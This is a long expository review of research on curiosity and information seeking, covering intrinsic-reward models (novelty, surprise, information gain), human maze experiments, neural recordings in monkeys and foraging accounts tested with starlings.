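A player in the Horizon Task can stop exploring after a few plays because the game is short and there is little to discover. Outside the laboratory, people can keep finding new things indefinitely, whether or not the search is useful. To study why they might continue, researchers use an idea from machine learning called intrinsic reward, a reward that a learning program gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning, in addition to any points or money.

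*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares three intrinsic rewards. In the formulas below, a state s is a situation a person can be in, such as looking at a particular picture. P is the person's estimate of a probability, based on what she has seen so far.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
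| Novelty | −log P(s) | She has rarely been in this state |
| Surprise | −log P(s, given the previous state and action) | She did not expect her action to lead here |
| Information gain | Σ P_old × log(P_old/P_new) | The result changes her estimate of where the action leads |

The sum in the last row runs over all the states her action could lead to. P_old and P_new are her estimates of each state's probability before and after she sees the result.

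Novelty and surprise often go together, but something can be novel without being surprising. A woman who climbs to her attic once a year is in a place she rarely visits, but she isn't surprised to be there, because she knows where the ladder leads.

When an outcome is truly random, it can produce much more surprise than information gain. Suppose that pressing a button lights either a red or a green lamp with equal probability. A person who has never pressed it assumes even odds, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had already seen each lamp once. If the first press lights the red lamp, her surprise is 1 bit. Her estimate of the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, an information gain of 0.085 bits.

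After 100 presses, 50 of them red, her estimate is again 1/2. If the next lamp is red, her surprise is still 1 bit, but her estimate barely changes. Her information gain is only about 0.00007 bits. She can't predict the lamp any better than at the start, but she has almost nothing left to learn about the button.

This creates what machine learning researchers call the noisy TV problem. If a program that earns reward for surprise comes across a television showing random static, it may watch forever and neglect its task, because every new picture is unpredictable and earns more reward. A program that earns reward for information gain eventually moves on, because watching static soon stops improving its predictions.

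Novelty can cause the same problem as surprise if the television has enough different pictures. Suppose a program spends 40% of its time watching 50 pictures in random order. Each picture makes up 0.8% of what the program sees, so its novelty is about 7 bits. A picture the program sees on 10% of its steps has a novelty of 3.3 bits. The random pictures remain more novel even after the program has seen all of them many times.

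### A maze with a random region

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a maze that works like a noisy television and asked people to find money in it. The maze had 61 pictures, three of which were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each of the other pictures had three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture or back to the same one. Participants had to reach any of the goals five times, starting again near the beginning each time, and were paid the value of each goal they reached. The researchers told them about the three goals but not how many pictures there were or how they were connected.

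Six of the pictures formed a path to a goal. On each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap pictures, from which a participant had to find her way back to the start of the path. The third disk did nothing on most of them, but on the fourth picture it led at random to one of 50 other pictures. On each of those 50, two disks led at random to another of the 50, and the third, which was always in the same position, led back to the path. A participant who had noticed that position could leave whenever she liked.

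For any one participant, the path almost always ended at the same goal, since the chance of reaching one of the other two was about 1 in 100 million. The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to the 2-franc goal, 19 to the 3-franc goal and 17 to the 4-franc goal. After finding their goal, people in the 2-franc group could still hope for a better one, while those in the 4-franc group knew they already had the best.

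All 57 participants had a reason to explore during their first search. They learned to avoid the traps, and the share of time they spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second.

Over the next four searches, people who had found a less valuable goal explored more. They took longer to return to the goal and spent more of their time among the random pictures (both measures had correlations of about −0.5 with the goal's value). People in the 2-franc group searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also went back to the random region, although they could not gain any more money by doing so.

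Most participants knew the way to the goal by the end. When the researchers asked them to draw how the pictures were connected, at least 75% correctly drew any given link along the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. About 28% also linked the fourth picture to the one random picture they were shown, and half of those had never gone directly from one to the other. This half apparently understood how the region worked well enough to infer the link.

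### Were they still looking for money?

The 2-franc group is poor evidence that people explore for the sake of exploring, because its members had been told that goals worth 3 and 4 francs existed and could not know that these were practically impossible to reach. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it was economically rational for these people to keep looking, but question how much time the group spent in the random region.

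A purely financial motive should also have weakened as the rounds went by. Someone in the 2-franc group who found the 4-franc goal in the second round could have earned an extra 2 francs in each of four rounds, or 8 francs in all. Finding it in the fifth round would have earned her only 2 extra francs. People who kept failing to find anything better should also have become less hopeful. Players in the Horizon Task explored less when they had fewer choices left, but the 2-franc group did not detectably cut back. With only 21 people, a modest decline could have gone undetected. The data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one, which is moderate evidence that the group kept exploring at the same rate.

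The 4-franc group is a closer test of whether people explore without a financial motive, because these 17 people had the best goal and knew how much it was worth. Clicking was free, so exploring took only their time.

Even so, some of their detours may not have been out of curiosity. Some people may have forgotten the way, since this group drew slightly less accurate maps on average than the others. Others may have been looking for a shortcut to save time in later rounds. But the researchers may also have underestimated how much this group explored. They excluded four people who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, and three of those were in the 4-franc group. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but an unusually curious person would also have taken many steps.

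### Which reward fits best?

To find out what drew people to the random pictures, Modirshanechi and colleagues built four models of a participant. Each model estimates how much money every disk will eventually lead to. Three of them also estimate how much novelty, surprise or information gain, respectively, it will lead to, then take a weighted sum of the two estimates and choose with a softmax rule. The fourth has no intrinsic reward and explores only because its initial estimates of the money are optimistic. The weights could differ between the three groups, so a model could explore less once it had found a better goal.

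The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest, to avoid favouring a model that merely fits quirks of the data. The novelty model predicted most people's choices best, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model also did best in each of the three groups. When the researchers ran the fitted models through the maze, the novelty model came closest to people's behaviour across 43 measures, such as the share of time spent in the random region.

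The models based on surprise and information gain also roughly reproduced several features of how people behaved. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of that improvement probably came from people repeating the path they had learned, which can be predicted without a theory of curiosity.

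The three models with an intrinsic reward each had 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore present the novelty model as a compact summary of thousands of choices, and say they cannot be confident that it reflects how people think. The comparison also depends on how the rival models learn. The random region contains about a hundred disks that can each lead to any of 50 pictures. Someone who tried to learn each disk separately would keep gaining information for thousands of clicks, while someone who realised that all the disks worked the same way would soon have nothing left to learn. A participant who stayed in the region might have been drawn by novelty, or might have been a slow learner still hoping to find a pattern.

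A simpler task also suggests that people seek novelty. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, people chose among three options, and the best-fitting model included a bonus for options they had not met before but no bonus that grew with uncertainty about an option's value. Noticing that an option is new takes much less mental effort than tracking how uncertain one is about every option.

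### Learning progress

The main alternative to novelty seeking is the idea that people pursue learning progress, meaning improvement in what they know or can do. In *The Curious U* (2025), Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues use this idea to explain why curiosity often follows an inverted U. People tend to be most curious about things they partly understand, and less curious about things that are completely familiar or foreign.

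One of the theories they review, by Dubey and Griffiths, starts from the total value of what a person knows:

V = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that she will need to deal with subject i, and cᵢ is her confidence that she could do so correctly. If all subjects are equally likely to come up, she should spend her next hour on the one where that hour will raise her confidence most.

Suppose she starts a subject with 5% confidence, and successive hours of study raise it to 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%. The second and third hours each add 40 percentage points, while the first and last add only 5, so she should be most interested in subjects she has already begun to understand. If a subject is pure noise, her confidence never rises and she should leave it alone.

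The inverted U depends on the shape of that learning curve. If every hour taught her less than the hour before, she would gain the most from the subject she knew least about, and her curiosity should fall steadily as she learned. This is why Ten and colleagues say that pursuing learning progress produces the U only under certain assumptions.

Several experiments have found such a pattern. People reading trivia questions, for example, are most curious when they are moderately confident that they know the answer. Adults, children and infants have also preferred partly predictable sequences to fully predictable or completely random ones.

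However, a wish to reduce uncertainty would produce the same peak in the trivia results as learning progress would, because someone who is 50% sure that her answer is right is as uncertain about it as she can be. Ten and colleagues review seven theories that can account for the U, including Loewenstein's idea of a gap in knowledge. On his account, a person who knows nothing about a subject may not notice what she is missing.

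Pure noise is a better test because it is highly uncertain but offers nothing to learn. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave monkeys a touchscreen game with no food or other reward. When a monkey pressed a button, a puppet popped up from behind a hedge. One button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place every time. Another made its position vary moderately around a spot that moved every five presses, so a monkey could learn roughly where to expect it until the spot moved again. A third made the puppet appear anywhere at random.

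Monkeys often prefer a particular colour or side of a screen, so the researchers compared their choices with those in a version where the buttons made a sound but no puppet appeared. The puppet raised the share of presses on the moderately variable button from 47.5% to 57.1% when the other button was predictable, and from 46.4% to 59.9% when the other button was random. Monkeys were also quicker to press the moderately variable button again.

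Learning progress predicts these shifts, but only eight monkeys contributed to the first comparison and five to the second. The monkeys also didn't choose the moderately variable button noticeably more at the end than at the start, so there is no direct sign that they were following their own improvement. A simple liking for moderate variety would explain the results just as well.

The maze results are harder to explain by learning progress. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat learning progress as a form of information gain, because both disappear once there is nothing left to learn. Information gain predicted people's choices less well than novelty did. Some of the people also kept returning to randomness, whereas the monkeys turned away from it.

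This may be because the two experiments offered different kinds of randomness. The monkeys' random button always produced the same puppet, and only its position changed. The maze had 50 different pictures, and participants could click from one to the next. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling through short videos on social media when there are more rewarding things to do. A person would probably soon tire of watching static, even though she could never predict the next frame, but might keep scrolling for an hour if each swipe brought a video she had not seen.

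## Is there one desire for information or several?

One person pays to learn a lottery result a few seconds early, another tries an unfamiliar slot machine, and a third keeps wandering through a maze of random pictures after finding the best prize. All three are seeking information, but perhaps for different reasons. If a single desire for information explains all these choices, people who have a lot of it should seek more information than others in every task, and the brain might value information in much the same way wherever it comes from.

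### What should go together?

The most useful comparison would be between how much people pay for news they cannot use and how much they explore when exploring pays. The main theories predict different correlations between the two:

| Why people seek information | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| They want it for its own sake, whatever it is about | Positive |
| They treat all information as if it were useful, because it usually is | Positive |
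| They explore to make better choices, but pay for useless news to feel better while they wait | Near zero |
| They work out what information is worth, and pay for useless news only when they have not thought it through | Negative |

If differences in careful thinking explained both choices, the correlation would be negative, because careful thinkers would explore more when exploring is useful and refuse to buy useless news. A love of information and a habit of treating it as useful both predict a positive correlation, so finding one would not show whether people want information for its own sake or for its use. A correlation near zero would be evidence against both explanations.

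Chance errors in measurement also pull correlations towards zero:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A measure's reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5 even if the traits they measure are perfectly correlated.

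### Do different measures agree?

In *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023) compared what people do with what they say about themselves. Over 100 rounds, 279 students chose between Find Out Now, which gave them free early news of gains or losses, and Keep It Secret. They also filled in five questionnaires about their personality, curiosity, discomfort with uncertainty, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and what they would want to know in imaginary situations.

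Students who often chose early news of gains also tended to choose early news of losses (a correlation of 0.73). But their choices were almost unrelated to their questionnaire answers. Adding all 14 questionnaire scores to a statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions of when students would choose early news.

Unreliable measurement probably doesn't explain why the task and questionnaire scores weren't more strongly correlated. The correlation of 0.73 between the gain and loss rounds means that each score had a reliability of at least about 0.73. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.7, a perfect underlying correlation between task and questionnaire would still have shown up as about 0.7. The questionnaires also agreed with one another. For example, students who described themselves as open to new experiences also said they enjoyed exploring.

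Liew and colleagues conclude that information preference is not a single trait. They note that psychologists have found a similar gap between how willing people say they are to take risks and how they gamble in the laboratory. They also suggest that a task with many rounds, unlike a questionnaire, encourages people to look for patterns or guess what the experiment is about. A student's choices may then partly reflect her beliefs about the task.

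Even two lottery tasks can give different results about what makes news attractive. Liew and colleagues varied the chance of winning but kept the average win at 500 points, so a 1% chance paid 50,000 points and a 99% chance paid 505. Payouts were about 100 times more spread out in the 1% lottery, yet students generally wanted news more as a win became more likely. In the online coin lotteries of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, people valued news more when the payouts were more spread out. A preference for good news seems to have mattered more in the first task, and a wish to reduce uncertainty in the second.

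Liew and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the psychologist Daniel Bennett and others in which people who were keener on free information were less willing to pay for it. The same pattern appeared in two earlier datasets from the Melbourne card lottery. Nobody has a settled explanation, but people may choose in a different way when information has a price.

Differences in choice sensitivity could also produce this pattern, even if everyone wanted the information equally. Suppose two people both value early news at 1 cent, and it is either free or lowers their expected winnings by 3 cents. Under the softmax rule, with values in cents, someone with a β of 0.5 would choose the free news 62% of the time and the costly news 27% of the time. Someone with a β of 2, who chooses more consistently, would choose the free news 88% of the time and the costly news 2% of the time. Raw counts of choices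 are therefore a poor measure of how much people want information.

### Useless and useful information in the same people

There is little direct evidence on whether people who pay for useless news also explore more. The broadest comparison of tasks is *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure* (Jach, Cools and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people completed nine tasks and 15 personality measures. The tasks shared a single dimension, which ran from directed to random exploration.

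The personality traits that best predicted people's positions on this dimension included need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought), thrill seeking, tolerance of stress and extraversion. The traits most closely associated with curiosity, such as openness to experience, were weaker predictors. Jach and colleagues conclude that "curiosity" is a name for several mental processes, only some of which affect both personality scores and behaviour in tasks.

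The common dimension is some evidence for a shared trait, but that trait may not be an appetite for information. The dimension contrasts two ways of exploring, so someone could be at the directed end because she chooses carefully, without wanting information more than others do. The link with need for cognition would fit this explanation.

Another study suggests that people carry some habits over from useless information to useful information. In the Columbia experiment with two lotteries, Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) found that many people looked at the larger prize instead of the one they were more uncertain about. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* extended that task to situations where reducing uncertainty would earn people more. Participants still chose information inefficiently, even though this greatly reduced their rewards.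 If entirely separate motives drove the demand for useless and useful information, people should have dropped the habit in the second task. But they may have found the better strategy hard to work out.

The Horizon Task allows a rough comparison between exploring when the information can guide later choices and exploring when it can't. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students. The students picked the less familiar of two slot machines 55% of the time with six choices left and 51% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant in this sample.

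The reported spreads imply a correlation of about 0.26 between how often a student picked the unfamiliar machine in short games and in long ones (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.45). Students who explored more when exploring was useless therefore tended to explore slightly more when it was useful. The true correlation is probably higher, because each student played a limited number of games.

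That correlation may have little to do with curiosity, though. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also measured students' impatience by asking them to choose between, for example, $33 today and $80 in two weeks. Impatient people should care less about the later benefits of exploring, so they should explore less when six choices remain. But impatience was almost uncorrelated with exploring in these long games (−0.01), while impatient students picked the unfamiliar machine more often when they had only one choice left (0.35). The researchers suggest that impatient people may also enjoy taking risks. If so, a taste for risk could make someone favour the unfamiliar machine in both kinds of game, whether or not she wants to learn about it.

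Exploration may not be a single trait either. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues cite a 2018 study that compared people's behaviour in three kinds of task (foraging, repeated choice and sequential choice) and found no common factor. The evidence on individuals fits several partly related motives better than one general desire for information, though it does not rule out a weak common desire that other motives usually hide.

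### One signal for information and money

People could have several reasons for wanting information and still combine them into one value when making a choice. Kobayashi and Hsu looked for such a value in brain scans of people deciding whether to accept lotteries and whether to buy information about them.

Participants mostly bought information when it was useful, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between how often they bought it and its calculated instrumental value. But they also bought too much of it, especially when the lottery was good. Adding anticipatory utility to the model raised the correlation to 0.87, whereas adding a fixed bonus for information, or a bonus for each bit of entropy removed, did not improve the predictions. The anticipatory part of the model is a curve like Kreps and Porteus's W, so it describes the extra purchases but does not prove that participants were savouring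 a win.

Kobayashi and Hsu then trained a computer program to estimate the value of a lottery from patterns of activity in the striatum. Without further training, the program could also estimate how much the participant valued the information, with better than chance accuracy. Better lotteries tended to make information more valuable, but the program still worked after the researchers accounted for the lottery's value. A program trained on the value of information could also estimate the value of lotteries, from activity in the striatum and from activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is active when people judge what things are worth.

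Brain scans cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both lotteries and information. A scanner measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, and Kobayashi and Hsu point out that each cube could contain separate groups of neurons for the two.

### Single neurons

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues avoided this problem by recording from individual neurons in two of their monkeys. They recorded 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn from disappointment, and 294 in the pallidum, which sends signals to it. The monkeys saw two offers of juice, one after the other. The offers differed in their average amount of juice, how uncertain the amount was, whether the monkey would learn the amount early, and when the information and the juice would arrive.

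For each neuron that responded strongly to these features, the researchers calculated:

Value index = variation explained by the offer's total value / variation explained by all of its features separately

They estimated total value from the monkey's choices. On their index, a neuron that responds only to total value scores 1, and one whose responses are unrelated to total value scores 0. Many habenula neurons scored close to 1, so they responded to juice and information roughly in proportion to how much each affected the monkey's choices. Neurons in the pallidum varied much more. For example, one responded to information but not juice, and another to juice but not information.

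Habenula neurons fire less when an offer is better. When a neuron fired more than usual for a particular offer, the monkey was less likely to choose it, especially if it was the second of the two offers. The researchers stimulated the habenula with a weak current for half a second while a monkey looked at an offer. Stimulation during the second offer made the monkeys choose it less often, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect.

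This is good evidence that the region influences choices, although the current may also have activated nerve fibres that were only passing through. The evidence is weaker for a role specific to information, because the stimulation seemed to subtract a fixed amount from an offer's value, whatever made the offer attractive, rather than specifically reduce the monkeys' desire to know.

### Surprise about how much one learns

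The brain also seems to respond when people learn more or less than they expected. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, measured electrical activity on the scalp while people played the Melbourne card lottery. Besides causing a reward prediction error, each card could tell a player more or less about the result than she expected:

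Information prediction error = information gained − information expected

Suppose the first of the five informative cards is black. The player now has a 69% chance of winning, and her uncertainty is 0.90 bits. If the second card is also black, her chance rises to 88% and she gains 0.35 bits of information. If it is red, her chance falls back to 50% and she loses 0.10 bits. She expects to gain the average of these, about 0.12 bits, so a black card gives her 0.23 bits more than expected and a red card 0.23 bits less.

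If the first card is red, the pattern for information reverses. A second red card now makes the participant more certain that she has lost, so she learns more than expected even though the news is bad. This let the researchers separate the effect of learning more from the effect of getting good news.

One study looked at a brain response that occurs 200 to 350 milliseconds after an event and is usually more negative when a result, such as the amount won, is worse than expected. The response was also more negative when players learned less from a card than expected.

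However, the main analysis included only 15 of the 23 participants, because the others had too little usable data for each kind of event. A smaller version of the information effect also appeared when participants watched the cards that told them nothing about their winnings. They may have kept following those cards as if they mattered, or been learning how often each colour came up.

Brydevall and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit two explanations. People may find information rewarding in itself, or a surprising card may intensify their anticipation of the result, as in the savouring model of Iigaya and colleagues. Both predict a brain response to the same cards, so researchers cannot use that response to distinguish a desire for information from a desire for the feelings it brings.

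### Separate systems that meet

Finding signals for both information and reward in the same brain region can also be misleading. In many tasks, the option with the higher reward is also the one people know most about, so a region that responds only to reward will appear to respond to information as well. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, showed this by simulating a model that calculated reward and information separately. A standard analysis wrongly found both signals in each part of the model. The false overlap disappeared when they removed the variation that reward and information shared.

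They then applied the same correction to scans of 20 people who chose among three decks of cards. At the start of each game, players were told which deck to choose for six turns, which in some games left one deck untried. Before the correction, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region further up on the inner surface of the brain, each seemed to track both reward and information. After it, the ventromedial region tracked only how well the chosen deck had paid compared with the others, and the cingulate region tracked only how much the player could learn from it. The two signals came together in the striatum.

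Kobayashi and Hsu's finding that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the value of information seems to contradict this, but their participants bought information mainly because it was useful. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found that the ventromedial region also tracked usefulness, which they calculated as how much a choice would help a player earn more points later. The remaining information gain, beyond its usefulness, appeared only in the cingulate region. The two studies therefore agree that the brain treats the usefulness of information much like money.

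The evidence for a separate system is limited. The sample was only twenty people, and the most informative deck was always the one players knew least about. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues say that their task cannot separate the value of information from the decision to explore. Exploration may also depend on more than one region. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned 31 people and linked directed and random exploration to different parts of the right prefrontal cortex.

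The monkey recordings fit a similar arrangement. Neurons in the pallidum often responded to only some of an offer's features, while neurons in the habenula combined them. The brain most likely assesses different reasons for wanting information partly separately, then combines them with other rewards into a single value when choosing.

### What can a shared signal show?

A shared signal is good evidence that people and monkeys weigh information against money or juice when they choose. In a simple form, the value of an offer is:

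V = (weight on reward × reward) + (weight on information × information)

Someone who wants information as an end puts some weight on it whether or not it is useful. Someone else might have learned from experience to give it a weight that reflects how much similar information has helped her. If both would give up 1 cent for a particular piece of news, they will make the same choice, and the value signals in their brains could look identical because those signals reflect the current weight, not where it came from.

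People want money mostly for what it buys, yet the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond to it as they do to other rewards. In Kobayashi and Hsu's experiment, information shared a neural code with money, which doesn't show that people want information for its own sake.

Juice is closer to an end in itself for a thirsty monkey. But the habenula neurons responded several seconds before any juice arrived, to pictures of offers that mattered to the monkeys only because of what they predicted. The habenula also helps animals learn which situations lead to good outcomes, and Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that its signals guide both learning and choice. Learned values could plausibly affect choices through such a region, so finding a response to information there does not suggest that the value of information is unlearned.

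Separate brain signals for information and reward don't settle the matter either. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues conclude from the signals they found that information is "valuable on its own", but the brain might track information separately because it has to estimate it from different evidence. How much a player can learn from a deck depends on how often she has tried it, while its expected reward depends on the points it has given her. She would need to keep track of both even if she wanted information only to win more points.

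A more revealing experiment would record these signals while a kind of information that was once useful stops being useful. If the response to it faded, the weight would depend at least partly on experience. If the response persisted, the animal might want the information for its own sake, or might be slow to change an old habit. The monkeys kept valuing early news over many sessions in which it never earned them more juice, so the weight does not depend only on how useful that news has recently been. It could still reflect a lifetime in which information had usually helped, or a preference they were born with.

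## Could the desire be a rule of thumb for finding useful information?

A wild animal that learns early whether food is coming can usually use the news, for example by looking elsewhere. In a laboratory, an experimenter can make the same news useless, but the animal may still want it. People may likewise pay for useless news because a desire for information has usually helped them or their ancestors. If so, curiosity is a rule of thumb for finding useful information, and it should be strongest where information is most likely to help.

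### What should a person be curious about?

Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, work out what people should be curious about if curiosity exists to prepare them for the future. In their model, which Ten and colleagues review, a person's knowledge of a subject is worth p × c, the chance that she will need it times her confidence that she could deal with it. They assume that her confidence grows with her exposure to a subject, h, but by less each time:

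c = 1 − e^(−h)

Her curiosity about a subject is the rate at which more exposure would raise the value of her knowledge:

Curiosity = p × e^(−h)

If she is equally likely to need every subject, she should be most curious about subjects she has never encountered. But people often encounter the same things repeatedly. If p is proportional to h, so that she is more likely to need subjects she has encountered often, her curiosity is proportional to h × e^(−h), which is zero for a completely new subject and highest at moderate exposure.

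| Exposure (h) | Confidence | Curiosity if all subjects are equally likely to come up | Curiosity if familiar subjects are more likely to come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Someone who moves abroad, for example, should look up words she has heard a few times, because she will probably hear them again. A word she has not heard in six months is probably rare. But someone preparing for a test that picks words at random from a dictionary should start with the words she doesn't know at all.

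In the last column, curiosity follows an inverted U even though she learns less from each encounter than from the one before. The learning-progress explanation of the U, by contrast, works only if people learn slowly at first.

Dubey and Griffiths tested the model with 298 people online, who first rated their confidence and curiosity about 40 trivia questions. Participants could then reveal any of the answers, after a 10-second wait for each, before taking a ten-question quiz that paid 8 cents per correct answer. The researchers told one group that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and told the other that the questions would be chosen at random. As the model predicted, curiosity peaked at moderate confidence in the first group and was highest at low confidence in the second.

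However, the quiz gave people a financial reason to choose this way. When the quiz picked questions at random, each question had a 1 in 4 chance of appearing, so the answer to a question that a participant had no chance of getting right on her own was worth 2 cents. Someone who cared only about the bonus would also have started with the questions she knew least about. The experiment therefore shows that people can search sensibly when they are paid for it, but it doesn't show that curiosity follows usefulness without payment.

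### Are people more curious about useful topics?

Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, in *If it's important, then I am curious*, changed how useful a topic seemed without paying people to learn about it. They had 240 people read one short article about the biology of fruit flies and another about rats. One article emphasised how much research on its animal could benefit medicine, and the other questioned whether such research would help people at all. They randomly chose which animal got the favourable article.

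On a 7-point scale, curiosity rose by 1.04 points after the favourable article and 0.44 after the sceptical one. Participants then chose five facts to read from a list of eight, each shown as a label such as "Rat Fact 3201". On average, they picked three about the animal in the favourable article and two about the other animal. They could hardly have had a use in mind for any particular fact, since the labels gave only the animal and a number. They seem to have judged each fact by the usefulness of its topic, as someone using a rule of thumb would.

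The favourable article also made people feel they understood the topic better, and knowing a little about something can make people curious. To check whether this explained the result, a second experiment had 203 people read about fruit flies' reproduction, their importance to the environment or their value to medical research. The three articles raised people's sense of understanding by similar amounts, but the medical article raised curiosity the most. It was also the most surprising, so its usefulness may not fully explain the difference.

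Neither experiment shows that curiosity disappears when information is useless, because readers never came to see either animal as irrelevant. Even the sceptical article made its topic seem slightly more useful than before.

*Choosing increases the value of non-instrumental information* reports that people valued news of a lottery's result more when they had chosen the lottery themselves. This also fits a rule of thumb, because learning how a choice turned out usually helps people make later choices. However, they may also just care more about a lottery they picked.

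### Why have a desire instead of a calculation?

People often can't work out when information will help. A child who turns over a stone, for example, can't list every future decision that might depend on what is underneath. If people could always make this calculation, they would not need a separate desire for information. In *To know or not to know?*, a review of animal studies, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) argue that curiosity is valuable because it leads individuals to learn things whose use they cannot yet calculate. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, go further and argue that exploration should aim at learning for its own sake, with no attempt to maximise reward.

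In 2009, the computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis put the general argument in terms of two quantities. Fitness is the standard by which a designer, or natural selection, judges how well an agent does. Reward is what the agent itself pursues. The best reward to build in is the one that produces the most fitness:

Best reward = the R that maximises E[fitness of an agent that pursues R]

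An agent that can plan perfectly needs no reward besides fitness itself, but one with limited foresight can do better if it also gets a reward for something else, such as exploring.

Suppose a player has six plays and can choose between two slot machines each time. Machine A always pays 6 tokens, while machine B is equally likely to pay 10 every time or nothing every time. If she looks only one play ahead, she chooses A, because B's expected payout is 5. Now suppose she also gets pleasure worth 2 tokens from trying a machine whose payout she doesn't know. B is then worth 7 to her, so she tries it and then stays with whichever machine pays more. Over six plays, this earns her 9 tokens more on average than staying with A, not counting the pleasure.

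The same taste for the unknown loses her 1 token on average if there is only one play, but gains her 9 if there are six. A designer who did not know how long her games would last should therefore give her that taste if more than one game in ten had six plays and the rest had one. The player would then sometimes explore when it was useless, so she would be exploring partly for its own sake, although the designer cared only about tokens.

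People are more flexible than this player. When they had one choice left in the Horizon Task, they gave up almost nothing on average to try the less familiar machine. Either they do not have a fixed taste for the unknown, or they can override it when they can see on a screen that the game is about to end. A built-in desire may matter more when it is harder to judge how useful information is.

Such a desire could also have benefits that average reward does not measure. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) found that, in simulated foraging, strategies aimed at information gained slightly less reward than strategies aimed at reward, but gained it more predictably. An animal that would starve after a few bad days might do better with the steadier supply. *A neural network for information seeking* suggests that a preference for resolving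 uncertainty about rewards would also help an animal discover when resolving it is useful. An animal that sought only information it already knew to be useful might never discover other useful information.

### When bad news lets an animal leave

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, give a more specific reason why animals might want early news. A predator that learns its prey is certain to escape can give up the chase and look for something else. Let p be the chance of catching a particular kind of prey, s the time spent finding it, t the length of a chase and h the time needed to eat the catch. A predator that finishes every chase gets:

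Food per second = p/(s + t + ph)

If it can tell immediately when a chase is hopeless, it spends time only on successful ones:

Food per second = p/(s + p(t + h))

The researchers assume that animals leave out the search time s when they compare two options, because it is the same for both. The second formula then becomes 1/(t + h), so it no longer matters how often the prey escapes. An animal that compared options this way would always prefer the option with early news, unless the other gave a reward every time.

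They tested this with starlings that pecked lit keys for food. One key gave food 20% of the time, and its colour changed immediately to show whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, and its colour revealed nothing. Either way, the outcome came 10 seconds after the choice. If a bird chose the informative key ten times, it would get two rewards for 100 seconds of waiting, compared with five for the other key. But if it could leave after bad news, it would wait only 20 seconds for its two rewards, or 10 seconds per reward compared with 20 for the other key.

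The birds could not leave, but all six chose the informative key almost every time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. They still did so when that key gave food only 10% of the time. At 5%, they chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this was not reliably different from an even split. When it never gave food, they switched to the other key.

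The birds understood what the colours meant. When the researchers let them choose between colours, they chose the one that meant food over one that meant a 50% chance of food more than 80% of the time, and they almost never chose the one that meant no food.

In a second experiment, some starlings saw the informative colour only at the end of the 10 seconds. They almost always chose the key that gave more food. The foraging argument predicts this, because news at the end of a chase saves no time. However, a simple dislike of uncertainty would also explain this result, since the informative key no longer shortened the birds' uncertainty.

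The foraging argument also depends heavily on leaving out search time. If the odds match the starlings', a chase lasts 10 seconds and eating takes no time, a predator that can abandon hopeless chases gets more food from the 20% prey only if it finds each new prey within about 3 seconds. If the search takes 25 seconds, the same as the pause between choices in the experiment, the predator makes a catch every 135 seconds with the 20% prey and every 70 seconds with the 50% prey. So an animal with a preference as strong as the starlings' would lose food in many natural settings too.

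Vasconcelos and colleagues expect animals to neglect search time because animals learn the value of each signal relative to the same background. But if so, the preference is partly a side effect of how animals learn, not simply the best rule for finding food.

### Which animals want to know?

In the foraging argument, all the value of early news comes from bad news, because good news gives a predator no reason to change what it is doing. Animals should therefore want the informative option even when only bad news has a signal. One group of starlings saw a colour when food was not coming and a blank key when it was. They favoured the other option at first, but after several sessions they chose the informative one about 98% of the time. Rats also prefer the informative option even when food has no clear signal, according to the review by Ajuwon and colleagues. Pigeons, however, do not seem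 interested when only bad outcomes have a clear signal.

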